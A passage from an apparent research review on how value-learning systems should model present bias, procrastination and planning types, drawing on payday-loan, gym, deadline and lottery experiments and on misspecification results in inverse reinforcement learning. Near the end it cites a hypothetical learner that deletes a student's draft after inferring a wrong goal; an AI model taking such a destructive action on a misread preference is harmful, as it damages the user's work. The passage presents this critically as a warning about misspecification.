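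The payday estimates give this theory some support. Inexperienced borrowers had a β of 0.73 and a β̂ of 0.92, while experienced borrowers had 0.86 for both. If experience had taught borrowers how present-biased they were, β̂ should have fallen towards 0.73. If they had instead become only apparently sophisticated, measured β should have risen towards 0.92. The estimates match neither prediction exactly, but they are closer to the second.

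Experienced borrowers also made a mistake that sophisticated people would not. Like inexperienced borrowers, they overestimated how much a monetary incentive would reduce their borrowing, according to Heidhues and colleagues. The model predicts this because people who overestimate how much they care about the future will also overestimate how much they respond to future costs. If the later cost of borrowing rose by 5, the borrower in the example would expect to borrow 4.5 less but cut back by only 3.5.

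Other explanations remain possible. Allcott and colleagues suggest that borrowers may have been sophisticated all along and learned only how hard repayment is. Heidhues and colleagues note that nobody has explicitly tested for apparent sophistication. Their model also predicts that a person who moves to a new setting will start making the same mistakes again, like a dieter who learns that one diet is too hard but believes the next will work. But Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's participants carried over what they had learned to a different task, which counts against the prediction unless they saw the two tasks as similar work.

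A value learner should therefore not infer from accurate forecasts alone that a person understands their own goals. If it assumed the experienced borrower was sophisticated, it would accept their belief that they usually need 14 and have little reason to help them borrow less. To check, it could ask the person to predict how they would respond to a new fee or reward, then see what they do once it takes effect.

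### Forecasts that fail for other reasons

People also mispredict their behaviour for reasons other than present bias. They may underestimate how long things take (the planning fallacy), forget what they meant to do, or expect their future tastes to be too much like their present ones (projection bias). A learner that attributes all these errors to naivety about present bias will infer the wrong goals.

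Suppose a gym member has no present bias and joins because they expect a visit to take 16 units of effort and bring 30 units of benefit. A busy month then raises the effort to 31. They go home, just as a naive member would, but they are right to, because exercising is now worth −31 + 30 = −1 even when every step counts equally. A learner that interpreted this as a lapse in self-control and pushed them to go would make them worse off.

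In Acland and Levy's experiment, both groups of participants lowered their forecasts of how often they would go to the gym, including the group that had no incentive to keep going. They made their first forecasts at the start of the autumn semester and the later ones several weeks into it. Acland and Levy rule out the possibility that participants were gradually learning about their present bias, and suggest that they had not foreseen how little time they would have. The raw gap between forecast and actual attendance therefore overstates naivety about present bias.

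Forgetting can make people's forecasts of their own behaviour wrong even when nothing tempts them to change plans. Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, let participants earn a prize on each of ten days by remembering to log in to a website. Beforehand, they chose between this arrangement and a fixed chance of winning the prize whatever they did. Someone who would accept the fixed chance only if it were at least 80% expects to remember on about eight days out of ten. If they then log in on only five days, they have overestimated their memory.

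By this measure, 56% of participants were too optimistic, 29% were accurate and 15% were too pessimistic. Everyone presumably wanted the prize throughout, so a learner would be wrong to infer from the missed days that people had changed their minds. It should send them a reminder rather than offer a penalty contract.

Projection bias can make forecasts too high or too low. Augenblick and Rabin's participants wanted to do 4–12% fewer tasks when they decided just after working instead of just before. The decision could be about work on another day, when they would no longer be tired, so a learner that asked only tired people would underestimate how much work they were willing to do.

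At Berkeley, projection bias made people underestimate how much they would come to like exercise. Acland and Levy estimate that about a third of the participants with the $100 offer formed a gym habit worth as much to them as an extra $2.60 per visit. Participants had expected an effect of less than $0.25. Someone who turns down a gym membership may be wrong about how much they would enjoy it after a month, and a learner that treated the refusal as a settled preference would repeat the mistake. But the habit largely faded over the semester break, so a month of regular visits would not prove that the person had a lasting taste for exercise either.

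A learner can tell some of these errors apart by changing when it asks. Someone who was too optimistic about their free time will probably say no to a visit if asked the evening before, once they know how busy the next day will be. A naive person with present bias will still say yes then, but change their mind when it is time to go. If a reminder gets someone to go, forgetting is the more likely explanation.

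## What procrastination and deadlines show

A value learner cannot always ask people for forecasts, but it can often see when they finish tasks such as a tax return or an essay. Naive people should put off unpleasant tasks the longest, so completion dates seem like an easy way to identify them.

### One task, four dates

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a person has to miss one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they choose, so it doesn't affect the timing. With β = 1/2, the person counts the loss of today's film at full value and the loss of any later film at half.

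| Date | Cost of writing today | Cost of writing on each later date, as seen today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5, 4 or 6.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 or 6.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | None |

A person with no present bias compares 3, 5, 8 and 13, and writes the report on date 1.

On date 1, a naive person compares a loss of 3 from writing the report now with a loss of 2.5 from writing it on date 2, so they wait. On date 2 they compare 5 with 4 and wait again. On date 3 they compare 8 with 6.5 and wait once more. They write the report on date 4 and miss the best film.

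A sophisticated person knows that they would wait on date 3, because 6.5 is less than 8. Waiting on date 2 would therefore mean writing the report on date 4, so they would write it on date 2, because 5 is less than 6.5. Knowing this, they wait on date 1, because 2.5 is less than 3, and write the report on date 2.

A resolute person who makes a plan on date 1 also chooses date 2. When date 2 comes, they would rather wait until date 3, but they keep to the plan. If they had planned before date 1, when β discounts all four costs equally, they would have chosen date 1 and looked like someone with no present bias.

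Waiting until date 4 therefore points to naivety, while writing on date 2 fits both the sophisticated and the resolute models. A partially naive person with β̂ above 0.625 also keeps expecting to write the report on the next date and ends up writing it on date 4. Such a person may foresee almost three-quarters of their present bias, far more than most people did in the studies in the previous section.

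Delay can mislead a learner most when the task is optional. Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, prove that naive people still finish optional tasks no earlier than sophisticated people do. Suppose the report is optional, and a learner that knows the costs sees that the person never writes it. The table shows what the learner can conclude about the reward.

| Person | Never writes the report if the reward is below |
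|---|---|
| No present bias | 3 |
| Resolute, planning on date 1 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | 6 |
| Naive | 26 |

Every week, a naive person with a reward of 20 for the report intends to write it. On date 4 the cost is 13 and they count the reward as only 10, so they give up. A learner that assumed any other model would wrongly conclude that they hardly cared about the report.

### Deadlines that students set for themselves

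People who foresee their own delays may want an earlier deadline. In the best-known study of this, *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let students choose their own deadlines, for writing tasks on a course for executives in one experiment and for proofreading in another. Students who missed a deadline received a penalty that grew with the delay. Even so, 73% of students in the first experiment and all in the second set at least one early deadline. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that students without early deadlines did worst, and that those who set their own did better, especially if they spaced them evenly.

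*Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) reanalysed the raw data and found weaker support. In the first experiment, students who set deadlines got significantly better final grades, but their improvement on the tasks with deadlines was not statistically significant. In the second, deadlines improved performance but made students dislike the task more.

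Bisin and Hyndman then ran their own experiment with 278 students at New York University. The students had to put lists of 150 or 200 words into alphabetical order, and each list usually took less than an hour. Some students had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each. Students who missed a deadline lost the payment for that list.

About 31% of the students who could set a deadline for a single list did so. With three lists, between 33% and 62% set a deadline for the first list, depending on the session. The table shows the share of lists that students completed.

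| | No early deadlines | Deadlines set by the researchers | Deadlines set by the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 46% | Not tested | 57% |
| Three lists | 47% | 41% | 37% |

The difference for one list could easily be due to chance. With three lists, students who could set their own deadlines completed significantly fewer than students who had none. Many started shortly before a deadline, made a mistake and ran out of time to find it. Of those who gave up on the first list, 92% never attempted the second. Beforehand, students had estimated their chance of finishing all three at 83% to 90% on average.

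Bisin and Hyndman describe another experiment, in which Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) paid students to study for 75 hours over five weeks. Weekly targets, such as 15 hours in the first week, did not lead more students to finish.

Choosing a deadline is therefore poor evidence that a person is sophisticated. A fully sophisticated student would set only deadlines they expected to help, and would be right on average. These students seem to have known that they might delay, but not how often they would make mistakes or give up.

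Bisin and Hyndman also tried to identify which students were present-biased, using survey answers rather than estimates of β. They worked out which answers, such as describing oneself as less conscientious, were associated with setting a deadline, and classed students with similar answers as present-biased. These students, about 42% of the sample, finished later than the others when they had one list, but not when they had three. Bisin and Hyndman suggest that repeated tasks prompt people to control themselves.

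That conclusion depends on treating deadlines as a sign of present bias, which is doubtful given how many people accept commitment contracts by mistake. The method also cannot distinguish fully naive students from those with no present bias, because neither group would see a need for a deadline.

### Whether self-aware people delay less

Cerrone and Lades tested the prediction that naive people finish later than sophisticated ones. They asked students at Royal Holloway, near London, to put letters into envelopes on one of three consecutive Tuesdays. The job was 20 letters on the first date, 35 on the second and 60 on the third. Everyone who did it received £8 one week after the last date.

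The researchers estimated each student's β from choices between payments at different times. Of the 125 students with usable data, 49 were present-biased. The researchers classed these 49 as sophisticated if they described themselves as people who delay things, and as naive otherwise.

| | Naive (18 students) | Sophisticated (31 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average β | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Worked on the first date | 72% | 39% |
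| Average date planned | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Average date of those who did the work | 1.4 | 1.9 |

In the sophisticated group, 97% said they had recently put off something they should have done earlier, compared with 56% of the naive group. This was the opposite of the prediction. Cerrone and Lades suggest that procrastination is a habit, and that people with a strong habit are more aware of it.

However, the experiment is weak evidence against the model because the "naive" students predicted their own behaviour accurately. Many of those who said they didn't delay things were probably right. The amount of work also rose steeply, so if effort is proportional to the number of letters, a student should put off the first date only if their β is below 20/35, or about 0.57. A student with the average β of either group should not have waited. A learner also shouldn't expect longer delays from everyone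 who claims to be a procrastinator, because students' descriptions of themselves predicted who worked later among those who were present-biased, but not across all 125.

### Optimism about free time

People may also postpone work because they expected to have more time. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) compare this explanation with present bias in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*. In their model, the effort of a day's work rises with the square of the amount. Someone who divides ten tasks between Monday and Wednesday will plan five for each day. If they have a present bias of β = 2/3, they will want to do only four on Monday. But a person with no present bias will also do four if an unexpected errand on Monday adds as much work as two tasks.

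Breig and colleagues separated the two explanations by showing people their own past behaviour. Someone who learns that they are present-biased will still want to do just as little on Monday evening, but they have more reason to commit in advance. If they learn instead that Mondays are busier than they thought, they can plan more realistically and will need to change the plan less.

In the experiment, 209 students divided ten short computer tasks between Monday and Wednesday evenings, and could change the division on Monday evening. At the start of the second week, about half saw a neutral summary of whether they had moved any tasks and how their bedtimes had compared with their predictions. Among students who had put work off in the first week, those who saw the summary put off less work in the second. They also became more willing to commit themselves, so both explanations seem to be partly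 right.

Breig and colleagues then compared each student who had moved tasks and seen the summary with a similar student who had not seen it. They attributed 39% of cases to optimism, 25% to present bias and 21% to both, while 15% fitted neither. These shares are rough because they probably describe around 30 people. Only about 30% of all the students moved any tasks in the first week, and half of those did more on Monday than they had planned.

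Some optimism may be wishful thinking. In the experiment in *Motivated Procrastination* (2024), workers had four weeks to complete a tedious task of unknown length. When they had more room to believe what suited them, they became more optimistic about the remaining effort and put off more work. The paper attributes this optimism to selective memory.

Optimism and present bias call for different kinds of help. An optimistic person may only need a record of how their earlier plans turned out, but someone with present bias can know that record well and still want to put the task off.

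### People who finish early

A four-day online experiment in Canada produced the opposite of procrastination. Its 82 participants had to transcribe lines of Greek letters to earn $25 at the end of the week. Each day they decided whether to do all the work that day or wait, and the number of lines depended on the day they chose.

The experiment used a method from the economist David Freeman for distinguishing naive from sophisticated people by their actions. For example, suppose a person with β = 0.7 has to transcribe 16 lines on day 1, 20 on day 2 or 25 on day 3. If only days 1 and 3 are available, they work on day 1, because 16 is less than 0.7 × 25 = 17.5. If day 2 is available as well, the types behave differently:

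- A naive person plans to work on day 2, since 0.7 × 20 = 14, but then puts it off until day 3. Adding a date that they never use has made them finish later.
- A sophisticated person foresees this and works on day 1, although they would have waited if day 2 had been the last date.
- A resolute person, whom the experiment did not consider, would plan to work on day 2 and do so.

Only 1% of the usable sets of choices showed the naive pattern and 9% the sophisticated one. Choosing at random would have produced 11% and 28%. More than 80% of the sets showed no inconsistency, mostly because people worked on the first day they could. Even when waiting would have reduced the work, they chose to start at once 52% of the time.

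The quasi-hyperbolic model can fit these choices only with a β of about 1.54, which means people count future effort more heavily than present effort. That contradicts most earlier experiments, including several that used the same transcription task and found present bias. In those experiments people could split the work between dates, so they could start and still leave most of it for later. The researchers therefore think the most likely explanation is that people like to get a task started. They doubt that participants were trying to avoid further decisions, because the tendency was no stronger on Monday, when more decisions lay ahead, than on Tuesday.

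If people want to get a task out of the way, a learner should include this in their reward function. Someone who transcribes 25 lines today instead of 16 later must value finishing early at nine lines of work or more, even if they have no present bias. A learner that ignored this would have to conclude that they enjoyed transcribing or cared unusually strongly about the future. The extra work in the experiment took only about six minutes, though, so people may behave differently when a task takes days.

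### Present bias when a choice is certain to count

Most experiments ask people for many choices and then carry out one of them at random. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, tested whether this hides present bias. Online workers divided a tedious counting task between two Wednesdays a week apart. They made their choices on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, when the work was imminent. The groups differed in how likely a choice made that Wednesday was to be carried out. The analysis covers the 180 workers who completed the experiment.

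| Chance that the choice would count | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.28 |

The usual method, in which a worker's choice had a 10% chance of counting, gave a typical estimate of the weight workers give future effort. When the choice was certain to count, workers seemed to give future effort less than a third of the weight of present effort.

This difference matters a lot for procrastination. In the example with four dates, everyone with a β of 0.90 writes the report on date 1, so a learner could not tell the types apart. With a β of 0.28, a naive person writes it on date 4, a resolute person on date 2 and a sophisticated person on date 1.

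The 0.28 estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.19) and does not differ significantly from the estimate at 50%. The two lowest estimates also come from the groups that knew in advance how much work they could save by waiting, and that knowledge, rather than certainty itself, may have lowered them. But if Reddinger is right, a learner that takes its β from typical experiments will underestimate present bias in everyday life, where a decision to put something off takes effect at once. Uncertainty might also explain why there was so little present bias in the Canadian experiment, but not why people preferred to do extra work early.

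### What a learner can infer from a delay

*Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task* compares simulated patterns of delay with real data and finds several plausible causes, including waiting for more interesting tasks. People who finish equally late can therefore want different things and need different help.

| Cause of the delay | What the person wants | What would help |
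|---|---|---|
| Naivety about present bias | To do the task soon, but not today | An earlier deadline with enough time to correct mistakes |
| Forgetting | To do the task as planned | A reminder |
| Waiting for a better day | To do the task when it takes less effort | Nothing, since the delay is sensible |
| Optimism about free time | To do the task when they are less busy | A record of how earlier plans turned out |

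Heidhues and Strack's result implies that completion dates alone will rarely identify the cause. A learner can find out more by recording when the person intends to do the task. In the example with four dates, a naive person first plans to do it on date 2, then date 3, then date 4, although they knew from the start what doing the task on each date would involve. Repeated postponement without any surprise is good evidence of at least partial naivety. If the person postpones only when other work turns up, optimism is more likely. Someone who is waiting for a better day can say so in advance, and will act when an easy day comes.

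Reminders are a simple way to test for forgetting, but when Bisin and Hyndman offered students daily reminders for $3, none bought them, and a quarter refused them even for free. Students who could have reminders were more likely to set deadlines than students who could not, so deadlines were probably not a substitute for reminders. A software fault destroyed the data on whether the reminders helped.

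A learner should also not treat lateness as a sign that the person does not care. Someone who writes an optional report on date 4 has accepted the highest cost, so the reward must be worth at least 13 to them if they have no present bias, and at least 26 if their β is 1/2. If they had written it on date 1, the learner could have concluded only that the reward was worth at least 3 in the first case and at least 6 in the second.

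## Whether people keep plans without outside commitment

Economists have looked in the laboratory for resolute people, who keep to a plan even when they would rather drop it. Participants choose in two stages, designed so that naive, resolute and sophisticated people would each behave differently.

### Lotteries in two stages

Hey and Lotito gave 50 students at the University of York twelve problems similar to McClennen's draw. In one, a student could take a ticket that had a 25% chance of paying £31 and otherwise paid £1. The student could instead enter a draw with a 25% chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50.

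As in McClennen's example, a student may at first prefer to enter the draw and then gamble, because this gives a 20% chance of £50 overall. On reaching the second choice, however, the student may prefer the certain £30. A naive student then takes the £30, a resolute one gambles, and a sophisticated one chooses the ticket at the start.

Choices alone do not always separate the types. In another problem, there was no ticket and everyone went straight into the draw. Both naive and sophisticated people would then take the £30 if they got the chance. Hey and Lotito therefore also asked the students to bid for the right to play each problem. Suppose a student values a 20% chance of £50 at £7 and a 25% chance of £30 at £6. If the student is naive, they bid £7 because they expect to gamble. If they are sophisticated, they bid £6. If they are resolute, they bid £7 and do gamble.

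Hey and Lotito inferred the students' plans from their bids instead of asking about them, because the question might prompt people to make a plan they would not otherwise have made. Forcing people to carry out the plans they stated would have turned the experiment into a test of commitment.

People also choose somewhat randomly. When asked the same question twice in earlier experiments, they gave a different answer about 25–35% of the time. Hey and Lotito therefore fitted each model to all 24 of each student's choices and bids. The naive model fitted best for 25 students, the resolute model for 20 and the sophisticated model for 5.

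Some of these students may have faced no conflict. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, and their preferences never reverse in this way. Among the 28 students who clearly departed from this theory, Hey and Lotito classified 15 as naive, 12 as resolute and 1 as sophisticated.

Some of the classifications behind these counts are near-ties. Hey and Lotito give detailed results for one student they classify as naive. By their formula, these results imply a 34% probability that the student was naive and 33% for each of the other types.

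### Dividing money between two sides

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task with 71 participants in Rome. Each participant divided €40 between Left and Right. A computer then picked a side at random, and the participant lost the money on the other side. They divided what was left between a second Left and Right, and the computer picked again. Participants knew all the probabilities from the start. They played 27 rounds with different probabilities and received their winnings from one of them.

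Hey and Panaccione added a myopic type, who treats each decision as if it were the last. The table shows what each type would do in one of the problems, where the first Left has a 60% chance and the second an 80% chance. The figures are for a hypothetical person who is moderately risk-averse and gives large probabilities too little weight.

| Type | Puts on the first Left | Puts on the second Left, if the first came up |
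|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 of €40 | €13.80 of €20.00 |
| Naive | €28.88 of €40 | €19.93 of €28.88 |
| Resolute | €28.88 of €40 | €23.32 of €28.88 |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 of €40 | €17.04 of €24.69 |

The naive person also planned to put €23.32 on the second Left. But when they get there, they treat an 80% chance as if it were about 60%, so they spread their money more evenly. The sophisticated person foresees this and puts less on the first Left.

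The resolute model fitted best for 39 participants (55%), the sophisticated model for 16 (23%), the naive model for 9 and the myopic model for 7. (The paper's conclusion swaps the last two numbers, but its table and its discussion of the results agree on this order.)

For 35 of the 71 participants, no model fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. Many of these may be people with no conflict, for whom all four models predict the same choices. Of the other 36 participants, 22 were resolute, 6 sophisticated, 6 myopic and 2 naive. A separate test identified participants who clearly departed from expected utility theory. Among these, 24 were resolute, 7 sophisticated, 2 naive and 2 myopic.

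Hey and Panaccione also tested their method on simulated people whose type they knew. It identified naive and resolute people correctly every time, and sophisticated people 97% of the time. It misclassified 12 of 100 myopic people as resolute, which is too few to explain the resolute majority. However, this test used only one set of preferences, and the method would do worse with people whose choices were closer to expected utility theory.

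### When people do not know the probabilities

Preferences can also conflict over time under ambiguity, when people do not know the probabilities. In *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Georgalos (2016) studied this with 58 people in Britain, using a transparent box in which a fan kept 20 coloured balls moving. Participants could see roughly how common each colour was but could not count the balls.

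In each of 60 questions, participants divided tokens between blue, red and yellow. They then learned that one colour had not come up, lost the tokens they had put on it, and could redivide the rest between the other two. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may weigh those two colours differently after this news than before.

Georgalos (2020), a revised version of the paper, gives an example of how the types differ. A naive person who dislikes ambiguity responds to the news by moving tokens towards an even split. A sophisticated person moves them away from an even split. They had held back from their favourite colour in case the news ruled it out, and they put more on it once they know it is still possible.

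At the 5% level, 27 of the 58 participants showed no significant departure from expected utility theory. Of the other 31, Georgalos classified 16 as sophisticated, 8 as naive and 7 as resolute. This is close to the reverse of Hey and Panaccione's result.

In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues again asked participants to divide money between Left and Right, but hid the probabilities. Participants saw boxes of flickering squares in two colours and had to guess the probability of each side from how common its colour was. Among 58 students in Bari who could win money, expected utility fitted best for 33, the resolute model for 21, the myopic model for 3 and the sophisticated model for 1. Among another 58 students who made the same choices for hypothetical money, expected utility fitted best for 39, the resolute model for 14 and the myopic model for 5.

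These classifications may be unreliable. A resolute person who perceives almost no ambiguity should behave almost exactly like someone who follows expected utility theory, so the two models should fit that person about equally well. Caferra and colleagues' resolute model estimates perceived ambiguity close to zero for two of the paid students. Yet it fits one of them far better than expected utility does (a log-likelihood of −104 against −156, where higher is better) and the other far worse (−420 against −153). Gaps this large in both directions suggest that something went wrong in the estimation.

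### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the four experiments, leaving out participants whose preferences showed no clear conflict. For Caferra and colleagues, it covers only the students who could win money.

| Experiment | People | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 28 | 15 | 12 | 1 | Not tested |
| Hey and Panaccione | 35 | 2 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
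| Georgalos | 31 | 8 | 7 | 16 | Not tested |
| Caferra and colleagues | 25 | Not tested | 21 | 1 | 3 |

The findings differ partly because researchers looked for different types. Caferra and colleagues did not include a separate naive type. A naive person makes the same first decision as a resolute one, so some of the 21 students they classified as resolute may have been naive.

Time to think may also matter. Hey and Lotito, who found more resolute students than they expected, suggest that the students used the 15 minutes for studying and practising each set of four problems to work out a strategy, and realised that they would do better to stick to it. Georgalos's participants had at most 90 seconds for each decision, and few of them were resolute. But thinking time cannot explain everything, since Hey and Panaccione's participants had less of it than Hey and Lotito's and were more often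 resolute.

How an experiment presents the task could push people towards one type. In Georgalos's experiment, the first division of tokens was already a complete plan, because it settled how much would be on each colour whatever the news. Inviting people to divide the tokens again may have suggested that they should change something, and anyone who did would look naive or sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione showed the probabilities for both stages on the opening screen, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead. They argue, however, that their software if anything discouraged resolute choices, because it presented the problem one stage at a time and never asked for a plan.

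Finally, the researchers had to assume a formula for how people weigh risk or ambiguity, and the wrong formula could lead them to classify people as the wrong type. This was probably not a serious problem for Hey and Lotito, who tried four combinations of formulas and found only two students whose type might depend on the choice. Georgalos cautions that his results are not directly comparable with Hey and Panaccione's, because both the task and the source of the conflict differed.

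A value learner should therefore not treat any of these percentages as the share of resolute people in the population. But the experiments show that people are rarely all of one type, and that some people's choices fit an earlier plan better than a fresh decision.

### From risk to temptation

The main limit of these experiments is that none of them tempted people to take something pleasant now instead of something better later. The conflict came from people's attitudes to risk or ambiguity, the two decisions were usually only minutes apart, and any winnings came at the end. The experiments therefore did not test whether people are resolute about exercise or saving.

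Hey and Lotito make this inference when they argue that their results cast doubt on models of saving in which present-biased people are sophisticated. The laboratory problem is similar in form, but keeping to the plan may be much easier there. A student who gambles as planned gives up a guaranteed £30, whereas a gym member has to start exercising when they would rather go home.

The students classified as resolute may not have felt any conflict. If they still took account of the risk they had already run, as Machina argued people may, they preferred to gamble even at the second choice and needed no willpower to do it. The experiments cannot distinguish these students from ones who would rather have taken the £30 but kept to the plan. Only the willpower of this second group would help someone keep a plan to go to the gym when they would rather not.

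Laboratory experiments may also make sophistication look rarer than it is. Students have to predict their own choices by working backwards through an unfamiliar lottery, whereas in everyday life people can often predict theirs from experience.

### New Year's resolutions and goals

A field study can show that someone is resolute only if it records both their plan and their later wish to drop it, and few studies do.

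In *The Resolution Solution*, Norcross and Vangarelli followed 200 people who had made New Year's resolutions in the 1980s. After one week 77% were still keeping them, but after two years only 19% were. If those who gave up had expected to succeed, they were at least partly naive, although some may have changed their minds for good reasons. Those who lasted two years may have been resolute, or they may have stopped being tempted.

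In *Auld Lang Syne*, Norcross, Mrykalo and Blagys (2002) compared 159 people who made resolutions with 123 who wanted to make a similar change but had not resolved to. Six months later, 46% of the first group reported continuous success, compared with 4% of the second. People chose whether to make a resolution, and those who were readier to change were probably more likely to make one. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of resolving from that of a stronger wish to change, which would leave people with less conflict to overcome.

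Randomly asking some people to set a goal avoids this problem. *Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill, Prowse and Rush, 2020) reports two experiments that did this with about four thousand American college students. Students who set a goal for how many online practice exams to take completed more of them, and there was weaker evidence that they did better in the course. Setting a goal for course performance had no significant effect.

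Nobody penalised students who missed their goals, so making a plan seems to have changed what they did. The simple naive model does not predict this, because a naive person already expects to do the work and replans when the time comes. The resolute model could explain it if the question led students to make a plan they would not otherwise have made.

Clark and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that students are present-biased but also dislike falling short of their own goals. Setting a goal then works like imposing a penalty on themselves for missing it. In the gym example, exercising is worth −1 to a member at the door, but if breaking their goal would cause disappointment worth −2, they go in. On this account, students who set goals to motivate themselves are sophisticated and use the goals as a mental commitment device.

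### Resisting temptation or avoiding it

Diaries come closer to recording the moment of conflict. For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues prompted 205 adults in Germany several times a day for a week to report any desire they felt. Participants reported nearly 8,000 desires, most of which conflicted little or not at all with their other goals. They acted on about 70% of the desires they did not try to resist and about 17% of those they tried to resist.

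The diaries are the best evidence here that people can resist temptation without outside help, but they do not show that people are resolute, because they do not show whether a person was following an earlier plan. Someone who wants a cigarette but does not smoke may, all things considered, prefer not to smoke at that moment. People may also be more likely to try to resist desires they expect to overcome.

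The same study found that people who scored higher on a self-control questionnaire reported less conflict and tried to resist their desires less often. In *What's So Great About Self-Control?*, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2017) found a similar result. University students reported their temptations for a week and their progress towards personal goals at the end of the semester. Students who had felt more temptation made less progress, but how hard they had tried to resist it did not predict progress.

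So people who keep their plans may often do so by encountering less temptation. Some may deliberately arrange their lives to avoid it, as Beth does when she walks the long way round to the cafe, which makes them sophisticated. Others may have no conflict, because they have good habits or do not much want the things that tempt other people. In *More Than Resisting Temptation* (2015), Galla and Duckworth found across six studies that people with more self-control had stronger habits for activities like studying and exercising, and that these habits partly explained why they did better.

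A value learner that sees someone keep every plan could easily mistake them for a resolute person. Suppose an assistant notices that its user never eats donuts on the way to work, and concludes that they can walk past any donut shop without giving in. It might then suggest a shorter route that passes one. This would not harm a resolute user or one who dislikes donuts, but a sophisticated user may have been taking the longer route because they did not trust themselves on the shorter one.

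## How a value learner should proceed when no single model fits

The assistant that suggests a shorter route past the donut shop has accurate records but the wrong behavioural model. No single model is a safe default, because the experiments found naive, sophisticated and resolute people, and people's awareness of their own inconsistency seems to differ between activities such as borrowing and exercise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no behavioural model will ever be completely free of error. Designers should therefore put more effort into improving the model when a wrong one would do more damage.

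### What a wrong model costs

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if a value learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate for an exponential discounter, it can infer a reward function at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one. On their scale, a distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all plans in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

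Small errors do the most damage when large costs and benefits almost cancel out. For example, suppose a person pays 1,000 now for a reward one step later, and their choices show that the deal is worth +1 to them. If they discount by 5% per step, the reward must be about 1,054. A learner that assumes 4% infers about 1,043. At the person's true discount rate, a reward of 1,043 would make the deal worth about −9, so by the learner's estimate the person should refuse it. If the price were 1, the same error would change the deal's value only from 1 to 0.98.

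Errors about choice noise are less serious. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that these errors do not change how the inferred rewards rank plans, because a wrong α only multiplies all the rewards by the same factor. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their result about discount rates extends to hyperbolic discounting.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They agree that, in the worst case, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the learner to very wrong rewards, but only by departing from the model at precisely the actions the learner happens to see. Under a further assumption, they prove that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average gap between the model and the person's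 behaviour, so a better model lowers the upper bound on this error.

The assumption is roughly that raising a reward never makes someone switch away from an option and later back to it. Sophisticated people can violate this assumption, so the guarantee may not cover them. In the project example from the section on the sophisticated model, the person accepts a reward of 21, refuses 24 and accepts 26.

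Hong and colleagues also tested their optimistic view on 10 people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and the learner had to infer where they were trying to land. The closer its model was to how people really played, the smaller its error. However, the learner had to infer only one number, and nothing in the game tempted the players to change their plans.

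A correct model of a bias can even make goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who looked seven steps ahead behaved similarly whatever they wanted, so the learner typically gave their true preferences a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who looked only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the learner typically gave their true preferences a probability of 50%.

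The gym example works the same way. Suppose again that k = 1, every benefit from 0 to 60 is equally likely and people make no random errors. Naive people can stay at home, drop out or exercise, depending on the benefit, while the other types each do only two of these. Watching a naive person once therefore provides 1.3 bits of information about the benefit, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Watching a sophisticated or resolute person once provides 1.0 bits, and watching a person who doesn't discount provides 0.9.

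This advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still worked better than assuming noise. Their simulations do not separate naive from sophisticated people, so they do not show how much worse a learner does when it confuses the two.

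### Fixed types and awareness

Designers have five main options:

| Approach | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assume one type for everyone | A discount function | It misreads everyone of another type |
| Estimate each person's awareness | Forecasts under several incentives | It mistakes resolute people for patient ones |
| Keep probabilities over types | Repeated observations in each area of life | It becomes confident in a wrong answer if the true cause is not on its list |
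| Learn the bias from data | Many similar tasks and some outside knowledge of goals | It carries a bias over to tasks where people plan differently |
| Ask people as well as watching them | Honest answers and a record of what follows | People may misjudge themselves, or act differently because someone asked |

The first option takes little work, but it can lead to absurd errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

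A learner that estimates β̂ can model anyone from naive to sophisticated, but not resolute people. At the gym door there are no later choices to predict, so β̂ has no effect. If a member with β = 0.5, δ = 1 and a benefit of 30 exercises because they planned to, no value of β̂ can explain it. The learner has to infer either a benefit above 32 or a β above 0.5. If it overestimates β, it will wrongly expect the same person to exercise when a friend offers them a guest pass.

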